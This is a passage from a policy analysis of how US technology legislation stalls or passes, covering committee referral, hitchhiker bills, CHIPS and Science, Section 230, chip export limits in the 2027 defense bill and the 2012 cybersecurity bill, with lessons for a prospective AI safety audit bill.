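Curry and Lee also recorded where each failed priority stopped. Their percentages work out to 30 failures under unified government. Filibusters stopped 10. In seven, one chamber passed a bill and the other did not, for reasons other than a filibuster, and seven more never got out of committee in either chamber. In four, committees reported bills but leaders never scheduled a floor vote. In the last two, both chambers passed bills but could not agree on a single text.

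The filibuster stopped 10 of the 69 priorities under unified government, or about 14 percent. Curry and Lee blame the other 20 failures on disagreement within the majority party. Their filibuster count is generous, since it includes cases where leaders gave up because they expected to fall short of 60 votes. The filibuster stopped no majority priorities in the last two Congresses they studied, from 2017 to 2020.

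Under divided government, the opposing party was responsible for 57 percent of failures, through the filibuster, the president's veto or its control of the other chamber. The remaining 43 percent came from within the majority. The filibuster accounted for just under a fifth of all failures, and vetoes and the other chamber together accounted for nearly two-fifths. Curry and Lee give no separate figure for vetoes. They counted veto threats that halted a bill along with actual vetoes.

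Despite these findings, the filibuster may still matter to an AI safety bill. Leaders may leave a subject out of their plans because they know they can't get 60 votes, so it never enters the data. Sponsors may also weaken a bill to avoid a filibuster, and the result can still count as a partial success. Curry and Lee acknowledge that such anticipation makes the rule's effect hard to isolate.

Curry and Lee's figure for internal disagreement may also be too high. If a majority leader likes a bill but gives the floor time to something else, the bill stops at the same point as one the party disagreed on. Press coverage tends to report disagreements more fully than a shortage of time, so some of the failures they attribute to disagreement may be cases of opportunity cost.

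The best-known cases support them, though. In 1993 and 1994 Democrats controlled the government and made health care their top priority, but they could not agree on whether employers should have to pay for coverage. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which now has the FRONTIER Act, never reported a health bill. In 2009 Democrats held 256 House seats but still needed Republican votes to pass their climate bill. Republicans spent nine months of 2017 trying to repeal Obama's health care law. They used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, but lost in the Senate 49 to 51 when three of their own senators voted no.

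Voters hear less about disagreements of this kind because a majority party has good reason to complain loudly about a filibuster but let its own disputes end quietly in committee. House Democrats have already had one such dispute over AI, about the draft of the Great American AI Act.

Majority parties also rarely win alone. In *Non-Party Government*, an earlier paper covering the years up to 2016, Curry and Lee found that most new laws, including landmark ones, still had substantial support from both parties. According to a University of Maryland summary of the paper, majority parties won clearly without the support of minority members and their top leaders on only 10 of 254 priorities, or 4 percent. This is somewhat encouraging for sponsors of an AI safety bill, because members of both parties already back one. But party leaders supported all 254 of those priorities, and an AI safety bill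 would still need leaders to give it floor time.

### The record of federal AI bills

For a poster at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin recorded how far 150 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2017 to August 2025 had got. Committees held 89 of them, or 59 percent, without acting. Another 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired, and 13 reached a calendar but got no vote. One lost a vote and three passed, none of them about AI safety.

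These categories add up to 146 bills, so four are missing. The poster's headline figure, an "action rate" of 4.23 percent, also doesn't match its counts. The rate is the number of bills that passed or were voted down, divided by the total, and four bills out of 150 is 2.7 percent. The poster compares its 4.23 percent with 6.25 percent for bills on all subjects and concludes that AI legislation faces a special bottleneck.

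The counts give little support for that conclusion. Three laws from 150 bills is 2 percent, slightly above the 1.7 percent for all bills and joint resolutions in the 118th Congress. The sample is small, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 5.7 percent, so AI bills may have done worse or better than other bills. The bills from 2025 also had more than a year left to pass when Khan and colleagues stopped counting, so some of those counted as "stalled" were still waiting for action.

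The poster's most surprising claim is that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Khan and colleagues tested 12 factors, including the bill's topic, the sponsor's party and the number of sponsors. They used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. Only the number of sponsors had a p-value below the usual cutoff of 0.05, at 0.027. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if the factor made no difference.

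With 12 factors, one significant result could easily occur by luck. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 is about 46 percent. Khan and colleagues say they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests, lowering it here to 0.0042. The finding's p-value of 0.027 is more than six times that cutoff, so it is not statistically significant after correction. The printed p-values are almost certainly uncorrected, since the other 11 range from 0.17 to 0.83 and a corrected table would show most of them at or near 1.

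The outcome the model predicts, whether a bill "stalled", is also a problem. If "stalled" means any bill that never reached a final result, the model has only four bills to compare with the rest. If it means the 89 bills stuck in committee, the comparison group is mainly bills that got no action, expired or sat on a calendar. A popular bill might then look more likely to "stall" because it got further than a bill nobody noticed. The model therefore gives sponsors of an AI safety bill no reason to turn cosponsors away.

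### What state legislatures add

State legislatures provide far more cases. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, studied 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026, when the yearly number of such bills grew more than 35-fold. Most never reached a floor vote. The paper also estimated that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate, which would be about 16 percent if the federal rate is the 2 percent in the earlier data.

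The study used a two-stage model to estimate what gets a bill to a floor vote and then, among the bills that get there, what makes them law. Separating the stages helps because a factor can matter a great deal at one and hardly at all at the other. A single model would blend the two effects and might miss both.

In these results, referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement across party lines was the decisive factor in whether a bill then became law. For a federal AI safety bill, this would mean that the wording matters first, because it affects which committees receive the bill, and a cosponsor from the other party matters most later. A campaign would therefore do better to check whether its wording could send the bill to several committees before collecting cosponsors.

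A legislative leader who dislikes a bill can send it to a committee likely to oppose it, so the referral may reflect existing opposition rather than cause the bill to fail. The state findings also seem to conflict with the earlier poster, which recommended dedicated AI committees to reduce delay. If bills get stuck in specialist committees, a new one could add to the delay, though much would depend on whether its chair wanted AI laws.

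Both stages are probably harder in Congress than in the states, because most state senates can pass a bill by simple majority and one party controls the whole government in most states. If cross-party support is decisive even there, it probably matters at least as much in the US Senate, where 41 members can block a vote.

### Thirteen years for a popular law

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Congress passed in 2008, bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic test results against them. Like an AI safety bill, it regulated a new technology largely before the harm had become common. It took 13 years to pass, even though hardly anyone in Congress voted against it.

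Representative Louise Slaughter, a Democrat from New York, introduced the first version in 1995. Scientists were then learning to identify genes that raise the risk of diseases such as breast cancer, and many people feared they could lose their insurance or job because of a test result. Congress dealt with part of the problem in a broader health insurance law in 1996, and in 2000 President Clinton barred federal agencies from genetic discrimination against their workers. Slaughter's bill lapsed at the end of each Congress, and she reintroduced it.

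The Senate passed a version 95 to 0 in October 2003 and another 98 to 0 in February 2005, and President George W. Bush supported the legislation. Both times, the House's Republican leaders and committee chairs did not bring the Senate's bill to the floor, although more than 200 members cosponsored a House version in the second of those Congresses. In Curry and Lee's scheme, this would count as one chamber passing a bill and the other failing to act.

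Employers' groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, were the main organized opponents. They argued that existing laws covered the problem, that there was little evidence of genetic discrimination and that the bill would lead to needless lawsuits. The evidence was indeed thin. In the best-known case, the railway company Burlington Northern Santa Fe secretly tested workers who reported wrist injuries, and in 2002 it agreed to pay $2.2 million. Supporters answered that fear of discrimination was itself harmful, because people were refusing tests that could help them and staying out of medical research. That kind of argument is hard to prove with court cases, and AI safety advocates are in a similar position.

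Two unanimous Senate votes had not gotten the bill through the House, but the Democrats' winning the House majority in the 2006 election did. Slaughter introduced the bill again in January 2007, three committees handled it, and the House passed it that April by 420 votes to 3.

The bill then stalled in the Senate, which had already passed it twice, when Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, placed a hold on it. He wanted a clearer separation between the rules for insurers and those for employers, so that workers could not use the employment rules to sue over decisions about their health coverage. Negotiators eventually agreed on new wording. The Senate passed the bill by 95 to 0 in April 2008, the House accepted the changes by 414 to 1 a week later, and Bush signed it on May 21.

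So one senator had delayed a bill for about a year, even though no senator voted against it. Majority leaders could have tried to override the hold through cloture, and the earlier votes suggest that they would have won easily. But that would have used up days of floor time, and Coburn was asking for fairly little.

The genetic discrimination bill was in several respects easier to pass than an AI safety bill would be. It created no new regulator, because existing agencies could enforce it, and most employers could comply by not collecting or using genetic information. Its supporters could also point to patients who were afraid to take a genetic test. The final law left out life, disability and long-term care insurance, where companies have a much stronger financial interest in knowing who is likely to fall ill.

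## Why do bills grow wider on the way to passage?

Technology bills often grow wider because sponsors add provisions to win votes, committees add their own sections, and leaders may fold the result into a larger bill that is sure to get floor time. By contrast, Louise Slaughter's genetic discrimination bill covered the same single subject in 1995 and when it became law in 2008.

A bill's width and force can change independently. Its width is the number of subjects it covers. Its force depends on which companies have duties, how strict those duties are, who enforces them and the penalties for violations. Suppose 54 senators support a bill that would require audits of frontier AI models. The sponsor adds grants for AI testing laboratories at state universities, and five senators whose states would get the money sign on. The bill is now wider, but every developer still needs an audit. The sponsor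 then exempts developers with yearly revenue below $500 million, which wins over three more senators. The bill now has 62 supporters and covers the same subjects as before the exemption, but it binds fewer companies.

### How new subjects get in

Trading provisions for votes is the oldest reason bills grow wider. A member who dislikes one part of a bill may badly want another. *Just How Unorthodox* (Reynolds and Hanson, 2023), a study of government spending packages, describes giving every member something to support as a well-understood advantage of bundling. The easiest provisions to add are those no other member minds, such as a laboratory or a land transfer in one state.

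Committees also widen bills, because members of each committee that handles a bill use the chance to insert proposals that have waited for years. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act avoided having eight committees do this by splitting the bill up. A single committee for AI would also reduce the problem, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a House select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

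Most unrelated additions come from the Senate, which has no general rule against them. In the House, an amendment must concern the same subject as the text it would change, a requirement known as germaneness. If someone proposes a farm amendment to the audit bill, any member can object and the chair will rule it out. The Rules Committee can waive the requirement, so party leaders can add unrelated matter, but ordinary members usually can't. Senators can offer a farm amendment to almost any bill. The main exceptions are spending and budget bills, bills under cloture, and bills on which senators have agreed to a limit by unanimous consent.

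The Constitution also requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. Senators get around this by taking a bill the House has already passed, deleting its text and inserting their own. The 2010 health care law began as a seven-page House bill on mortgage help for military personnel and ended at about 900 pages, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. In November 2026 the Senate did the same with a House tax bill to pass a law that speeds up permits for energy projects, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). That law also requires new data centers to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply, Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reported.

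The permitting law also shows how much a late substitute matters. Its negotiators published a compromise in September, heard complaints during the election recess and wrote a new version, called a managers' amendment because the senators managing the bill draft it. Other senators filed more than 170 amendments, but the Senate adopted only the managers' text, and the House then allowed no amendments. So a senator who wanted something in that law had to persuade the managers before they finished writing.

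Leaders do the same with the yearly defense authorization act, which sets military policy. In 2025 Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, filed a substitute that bundled generally uncontroversial amendments, while leaders tried to add the intelligence and State Department authorizations, according to Roll Call's *Nomination rules, defense policy headline the week in Congress* (2025). The House groups amendments into blocs. One bloc on the fiscal 2027 defense bill contained the full text of the TRUST Act, a bill about military vetting, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's summary, *H.R. 8800*. Members adopted the bloc by voice vote, so the summary lists no individual votes on the TRUST Act.

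House–Senate negotiations can widen a bill again. If the Senate version has money for laboratories and the House version has money for apprenticeships, negotiators offend fewer people by keeping both than by choosing one. Negotiators can also narrow the bill by dropping everything either side objects to.

Finally, bills grow wider when they are attached to a must-pass bill. Members vote for must-pass bills partly for what they contain and partly because they fear blame for a government shutdown or unpaid troops. Reynolds and Hanson cite a 2017 spending package that combined 11 of the 12 yearly funding bills with health benefits for miners and a land exchange in Alaska. Few members would have shut down the government to stop the land exchange.

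### Counting the hitchhikers

A hitchhiker bill becomes law inside another bill, so the usual counts treat it as a failure. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson (2019) used software to find these bills by comparing the wording of laws with that of bills from the same Congress that did not pass on their own. In a related paper, they compared each section of the Affordable Care Act with each section of those other bills and found hundreds of connections. Several led back to Republican proposals, although no Republican voted for the law.

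The 2019 study looked for complete bills that Congress had inserted into other laws over two decades. About half of all the bills that became law did so this way. Counting them doubles the number of members with at least one bill enacted, and the added members are more often from the minority party or outside the leadership. Senators benefit most, since more Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own.

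If the same ratio held in the 118th Congress, its 274 laws would have included about 274 other bills, and the share of bills that became law would be about 3.3 percent instead of 1.7 percent. This estimate is rough because the ratio comes from earlier Congresses and some large laws include dozens of bills.

The method also misses bills that lapse in one Congress and enter a law in the next, and bills whose best ten pages become law without the rest. Matching text doesn't establish who deserves the credit either, because two members may have received the same draft from an agency or a trade association.

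In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues at the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, later studied 30 years of bills in both chambers. They find that more bills now become law by being substantially embedded in other legislation than by passing on their own, though this varies a good deal between policy areas. Members who are good at passing their own bills are also good at embedding them.

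That last finding is in slight tension with the 2019 paper, which emphasized how many junior and minority members succeed as hitchhikers. Both can be right, since more members get something into law this way while the well-connected still get the most. A backbencher's AI audit bill has better odds inside a defense bill than on the floor, and better odds still if the backbencher has an effective partner.

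Reynolds and Hanson argue that adding non-spending bills to spending packages is an informal but fairly decentralized process. Ordinary members propose the additions, and the committees responsible for each subject still decide what gets in and shape the wording, usually with both parties involved. Reynolds and Hanson also cite earlier research by the political scientist Glen Krutz, who found that bills included in packages were more likely to provoke opposition or minority obstruction, and more likely to belong to a party's agenda.

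### From the Endless Frontier Act to CHIPS and Science

In May 2020 Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act. They wanted the United States to outspend China on research in fields such as AI and quantum computing. The bill would have given $100 billion over five years to a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation, which mostly funds university research, and $10 billion to regional technology hubs. It got no vote that year, and they reintroduced it in April 2021.

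The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that May by 24 votes to 4, after reallocating much of the money. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, home to two of the Energy Department's biggest laboratories, led senators who obtained about $17 billion for the department's labs. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, then the committee's top Republican, pressed for a reserved share for states that receive little federal research funding. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the chair, added a provision directing NASA to choose a second company to build a moon lander. Blue Origin, based in Washington state, had just lost that contract to SpaceX. By the time the bill passed the Senate, the new directorate's funding had fallen to $29 billion.

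Schumer, as majority leader, then replaced the text with a much larger substitute that added $52 billion for semiconductor factories and research. Congress had already created the chip subsidy programme in the defense bill that became law in January 2021, but had not funded it, and a chip shortage was now idling car plants. The substitute also included a China policy bill that the Foreign Relations Committee had approved 21 to 1, along with sections from the banking, homeland security and education committees. Senators added a trade title on the floor by 91 votes to 4. The package also banned the sale of shark fins. The Senate passed it in June 2021 as the United States Innovation and Competition Act, with 19 Republicans in favour.

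The House had begun with two narrow science bills, which it passed that same month by 345 to 67 and 351 to 68. Instead of negotiating from those, Democratic leaders wrote the America COMPETES Act, a package of nearly 3,000 pages. It matched the Senate's chip money and added $45 billion for supply chains, $8 billion for an international climate fund, easier green cards for foreign scientists and help for workers who had lost jobs to imports. A floor amendment let banks serve legal cannabis businesses. The House passed the package in February 2022 with one Republican vote.

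| Version | New technology directorate, over five years | Main other contents | Votes on passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Frontier Act, 2020 | $100 billion | Regional hubs | None |
| Senate competition bill, June 2021 | $29 billion | Chips, energy laboratories, foreign policy, trade | 68–32 |
| House COMPETES Act, February 2022 | About $13 billion | Chips, supply chains, climate, immigration, trade | 222–210 |
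| CHIPS and Science Act, July 2022 | $20 billion | Chips, a factory tax credit, research agencies | Senate 64–33, House 243–187 |

Both chambers had widened the bill. The Senate's version got 68 votes in a 50–50 chamber, while the House's lost nearly every Republican. The votes differed because of who chose the additions. The Senate's additions came largely from committees where both parties had bargained over them, while many of the House's were Democratic priorities that Republicans had already rejected.

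The committee that was supposed to merge the two versions then had more than 100 members, and it made little progress on trade or immigration. At the end of June the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, said there would be no competition bill while Democrats pursued a separate party-line bill on climate and drug prices. Chip companies meanwhile warned that they would build elsewhere, and Intel postponed the groundbreaking for a plant in Ohio.

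In mid-July the party-line bill seemed dead, and Schumer took up a smaller package. It had the $52 billion and a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories, and its supporters then restored the science agency provisions. It left out the trade, immigration, climate and cannabis provisions and most of the foreign policy. Each of these had determined opponents, and the chip money could pass without them. The Senate passed the bill on July 27. Hours later Schumer announced that the party-line bill had been revived. House Republican leaders urged their members to vote no on the chip bill, but 24 voted yes.

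The final law was narrower than either chamber's package but wider than the bill Schumer and Young had started with. Their own proposal had lost four-fifths of its money, and the remaining fifth was only permission to spend. Of the law's roughly $280 billion, Congress provided about $53 billion for chips and a tax credit worth about $24 billion, and left the rest to later spending bills. For 2024, the law authorized nearly $16 billion for the National Science Foundation, but Congress provided about $9 billion.

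Dropping a provision did not always kill it. The shark fin ban became law that December, inside the defense bill.

An AI safety bill can't copy all of this. The chip law mostly pays companies, and a company that objects to its conditions, such as a ten-year limit on expanding advanced chip production in China, can decline the money. Adding recipients to a subsidy bill tends to add supporters, but an audit duty is mandatory, so extending it to more companies adds opponents.

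### Indecency and Section 230 in the 1996 telecommunications law

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to open the telephone, cable and broadcasting businesses to competition, and hardly anyone considered it an internet law. An earlier version died in the Senate in 1994. The one that passed offered something to most of the industries involved. Local phone companies got a path into long-distance service, cable companies got relief from price regulation, and broadcasters could own more stations.

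Two amendments widened the bill that became the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to cover what people post online. In June 1995 Senator James Exon, a Democrat from Nebraska, proposed making it a crime to send indecent material to minors online or display it where they could see it, with up to two years in prison. The Senate agreed by 84 to 16. In the House, Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wanted parents and websites to control what children saw instead. They were reacting to a New York court ruling that the online service Prodigy could be sued for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards, which meant a company that removed nothing would have been safer. Their amendment, now known as Section 230, protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and let them remove material in good faith. It passed 420 to 4.

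Cox and Wyden had offered an alternative to Exon's approach, but the House–Senate negotiators kept both provisions. The House's negotiators also voted 17 to 16 for "indecency" as the standard, rejecting a narrower one that might have fared better in court. The whole act then passed 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate.

Civil liberties groups sued on the day President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency rules in *Reno v. ACLU*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the majority opinion that members of Congress had added the rules after the hearings ended or during floor debate, and that Congress had held no hearings on the provisions that became law. The rest of the act survived, including Section 230, which was meant to replace the indecency rules. Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 for cases involving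 sex trafficking, but it has outlasted those rules by decades and shaped the internet more than anything its sponsors were debating at the time.

Neither amendment had hearings, so that alone can't explain why one failed. Exon's indecency rules restricted speech under criminal penalty and left their central term vague, which gave plaintiffs a reason to sue. Cox and Wyden's Section 230 relieved companies of liability, so the companies had reason to defend it. An AI audit requirement would be more like Exon's amendment because it would impose a duty. Developers might challenge it in court, and a judge would look for a record of why Congress thought it necessary.

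### Chip limits in the defense bill for 2027

Three bills to restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China are now close to becoming law as attachments to larger bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to stop selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese manufacturers, and would apply American controls to those allies' companies if the allies didn't.

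All three bills went through a committee first. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2, although White House AI adviser David Sacks opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In March the committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0. By mid-July Senator Banks's office was circulating *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which reported that the Senate manager's amendment to the defense bill would include all three. Wicker, by then chair of Armed Services, had agreed to the location-tracking bill, but industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council wrote to congressional leaders in September asking them to keep it out, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

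By then a dispute unrelated to chips was holding up the defense bill that contained the chip provisions. The bill had cleared its House committee by 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, and its Senate committee by 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). But on July 14 a Senate vote to begin debate on it failed, 50 to 46, ten votes short of the 60 needed. Democrats blocked it because they objected to the war in Iran and to the bill's cost, although their leader, Schumer, was a sponsor of one of its chip measures. The House passed its version eight days later by only 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

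The situation changed in the autumn with a scandal at Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and returned 11 days later after President Trump intervened. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, publicly supported adding chip restrictions to the final defense bill. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the only lawmaker whose consent the measures still needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

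Scott's consent mattered because, by convention, the "four corners" are expected to agree to outside additions to the defense bill. These are the chair and senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. Mike Rogers, who chairs House Armed Services, cited disagreement among the four corners in 2025 when he opposed adding language to limit state AI laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. The GAIN AI Act, a weaker chip measure that would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers first, also fell out of the 2025 bill after lobbying by Nvidia that the White House backed.

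The text has become somewhat weaker. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have stopped companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, from servicing restricted machines already in China. The version Scott approved lets them do so with US permission. The ban on chip sales may also be shorter. Lau and colleagues described the AI OVERWATCH text that circulated in November as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, while Eastland describes a block on Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. But the two accounts may refer to different tiers of chip, and Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little overall.

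Neither chamber had voted on the final text by December 5. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step on December 3 to advance a shell bill that could carry the defense bill, the farm bill and temporary government funding together. That package would include the chip bills as part of the defense bill. Current government funding runs out on December 11. *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*, in The Business Times, reported that negotiators were also discussing disaster aid, a delay to a ban on hemp products and a tax break for films made in the United States.

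Joining the defense bill to the funding bill could help the chip limits, because a member who opposed them would have to vote to shut down the government to stop them. But their passage would then also depend on whether Trump accepts limits on the war in Iran. Some lawmakers fear that the defense bill could fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026), and some appropriations leaders oppose combining the two bills.

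Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump wants the defense money enough to sign almost anything that comes with it. That is plausible, but Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode the veto.

### What this would mean for an AI safety bill

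If the audit requirement were part of a defense bill, it would not need its own 16 days on the Senate floor, and it could pick up votes from members who have no opinion about AI. In their LegBranch article, Casas Salleras and colleagues also suggest that hitchhikers (bills added to other bills) attract less attention, so members probably judge them more on their merits and less on which party gains.

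A sponsor who used a must-pass bill would still need the agreement of the "four corners", which for an audit bill would probably be the leaders of House Energy and Commerce and Senate Commerce from both parties. Any one of them could refuse without a public vote. A must-pass bill is therefore a better route for a measure that lacks floor time than for one that lacks a committee chair's support. The chip bills had 42 votes in committee before anyone attached them to another bill.

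Less attention also means fewer people look for mistakes. A former congressman, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), regrets voting for the 1998 defense bill, which put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. The article uses this example to argue against the chip bills, but the satellite rule did backfire, and Congress loosened it only in a defense bill that became law in 2013. An audit law could go wrong similarly, for instance by setting a computing threshold that developers learn to stay under. Hearings might not catch such a mistake, but they would give people who build and test models a chance to object in public.

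Most AI provisions in defense bills so far have placed no new safety duties on companies. The bill that became law in January 2021 created the National AI Initiative, which coordinates federal research. The House's 2027 bill would set up a programme to report AI incidents within the Defense Department. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the Senate's version, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had proposed such an exemption so that developers could share information about the risks of frontier models. They introduced it as a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and as an amendment in the Congressional Record. Representative Bob Latta proposed a similar measure in the House Rules Committee's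 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Companies are unlikely to oppose a provision that lets them cooperate without fear of a lawsuit.

The chip bills are the exception, since they restrict what some of the world's richest companies can sell. They fit a defense bill because they concern China's military, and a scandal helped them. A general audit duty for AI developers fits less well. Negotiators might accept a version limited to models the Pentagon buys, which would be easier to pass but would not cover developers with no military contracts.

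A sponsor who accepts other people's provisions in return for votes should watch the few lines that require audits and fund their review more closely than the hundreds of pages around them. Changing "shall" to "may" in the audit requirement would make audits optional. So would authorizing a federal office to review them but leaving its funding to a later Congress, as the chip law did with much of its science.

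## Can a technology law pass against its industry?

Weakening a bill's requirements does not always win over the companies it would regulate. In 2012 the sponsors of a cybersecurity bill made its standards voluntary, but the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, still fought the bill. The table compares that bill with five other attempts since 2011 to regulate technology.

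| Measure | Position of the companies affected | Main votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act, 2012 | Chamber of Commerce opposed | Senate cloture 52–46 and 51–47 (60 needed) | Failed; a law without duties passed in 2015 |
| SOPA and PIPA (piracy), 2011–12 | Internet companies opposed, film and music companies in favour | No floor vote | Abandoned |
| FOSTA-SESTA (sex trafficking), 2018 | Opposed, then mostly in favour | House 388–25, Senate 97–2 | Law |
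| Kids Online Safety Act, since 2022 | Split | Senate 91–3 in 2024; a weaker House version 267–117 in 2026 | Not law |
| TikTok divestiture, 2024 | TikTok opposed | House 360–58, Senate 79–18 | Law, enforced a year late |
| Take It Down Act (intimate images), 2025 | Mostly in favour | Senate by unanimous consent, House 409–2 | Law |

Three of the six measures became law, but we can't infer from this how often such bills pass. Each is well known because it caused a public fight or ended in a striking vote, so a list like this would miss a bill that companies stopped by privately lobbying a committee chair. A different six could have included no laws.

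### Critical infrastructure

The cybersecurity bill is the closest parallel to an AI safety bill, because it concerned what private companies should do to prevent a disaster that had not happened. Its sponsors, Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, led the Senate's homeland security committee. Their first version, in February 2012, would have let the Department of Homeland Security set security requirements for companies whose failure in a cyberattack could kill many people or badly damage the economy, such as power grid and water system operators.

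In July the sponsors made the standards voluntary. Industry groups would propose them, a council of federal agencies would approve them, and companies that chose to comply would get benefits such as protection from punitive damages after an attack. According to Congressional Digest, the Chamber still thought the government would be too involved in creating the standards, and preferred bills that only encouraged companies and agencies to share information about threats. It also expected a voluntary programme to become mandatory. That fear was reasonable, because writing standards and staffing an office to review them takes the most time, and once both exist a later Congress can make the standards binding by changing a few words.

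The Senate voted 84 to 11 on July 26 to take up the bill, as Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* (2012) records. A week later, a motion to end debate got only 52 votes, with 46 against. The first vote was an easy one to support, since senators who planned to oppose the bill could still say that the subject deserved a debate. Republicans also wanted votes on amendments unrelated to computers, including one to repeal the 2010 health care law. Lieberman said the Senate could have finished the bill in September if Republicans had accepted a short list of relevant amendments, according to Nextgov's *Cybersecurity bill fails to advance in Senate* (2012).

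National security officials strongly supported the bill. Lawfare mentions letters to senators from the director of the National Security Agency and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also suggests that Harry Reid, the majority leader, voted no in August only so that he could call the vote again later. He called it again in November, a week after Barack Obama's re-election, and lost 51 to 47, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Floor Wrap Up for Wednesday, November 14, 2012* (2012). The US Chamber of Commerce had "lobbied fiercely" against the bill for a year, according to The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*. But its lobbying doesn't fully explain the defeat, because a few Democrats also voted no, some of them over privacy.

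Federal News Network reported that the Obama administration had said it would act alone if Congress did not. In February 2013 the president ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary security framework with industry. Companies therefore got something close to the programme the Chamber had opposed, except that an executive order could not shield them from lawsuits.

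By the time Congress returned to the subject, hackers had published Sony Pictures' private emails in late 2014, and the government had admitted in 2015 that others had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. In October 2015 the Senate passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act by 74 to 21. It protected companies from lawsuits if they shared data about threats, but sharing was voluntary. The Chamber supported it, while Apple, Dropbox and civil liberties groups objected that it would expose customers' data. Congressional leaders put the final text into the year-end spending law, which passed the House 316 to 113 and the Senate 65 to 33. The breaches probably helped the cybersecurity law pass, but it was the kind of law that business had asked for in 2012.

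Congress took longer to impose a binding duty. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a line that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. In March 2022 Congress required critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks to the government within 72 hours, again as part of a spending package. An earlier Senate bill had set the limit at 24 hours, and companies had pressed for longer. The duty also depended on a detailed rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline.

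This history suggests that incident reporting would be considerably easier to pass than safety standards in an AI safety bill. Even so, the earlier reporting requirement took ten years and passed only after a fuel shortage.

### Online piracy

The House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) set one industry against another. Film studios, record labels and the Chamber of Commerce wanted courts to be able to cut off foreign websites that offered pirated films, music and goods. Under the House bill, the attorney general could have obtained court orders requiring internet providers to block such a site, search engines to remove it, and payment and advertising companies to stop doing business with it. Google, Facebook and other internet companies, which would have had to do much of this work, argued that the bills would lead to censorship and make the internet's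 address system less secure.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA in May 2011 with no recorded opposition. Ron Wyden then placed a hold on it, this time openly, and no floor vote was scheduled until the following January. Opponents used those eight months to organize. House Judiciary Committee chairman Lamar Smith, who sponsored SOPA, began a markup of that bill in December but never finished it.

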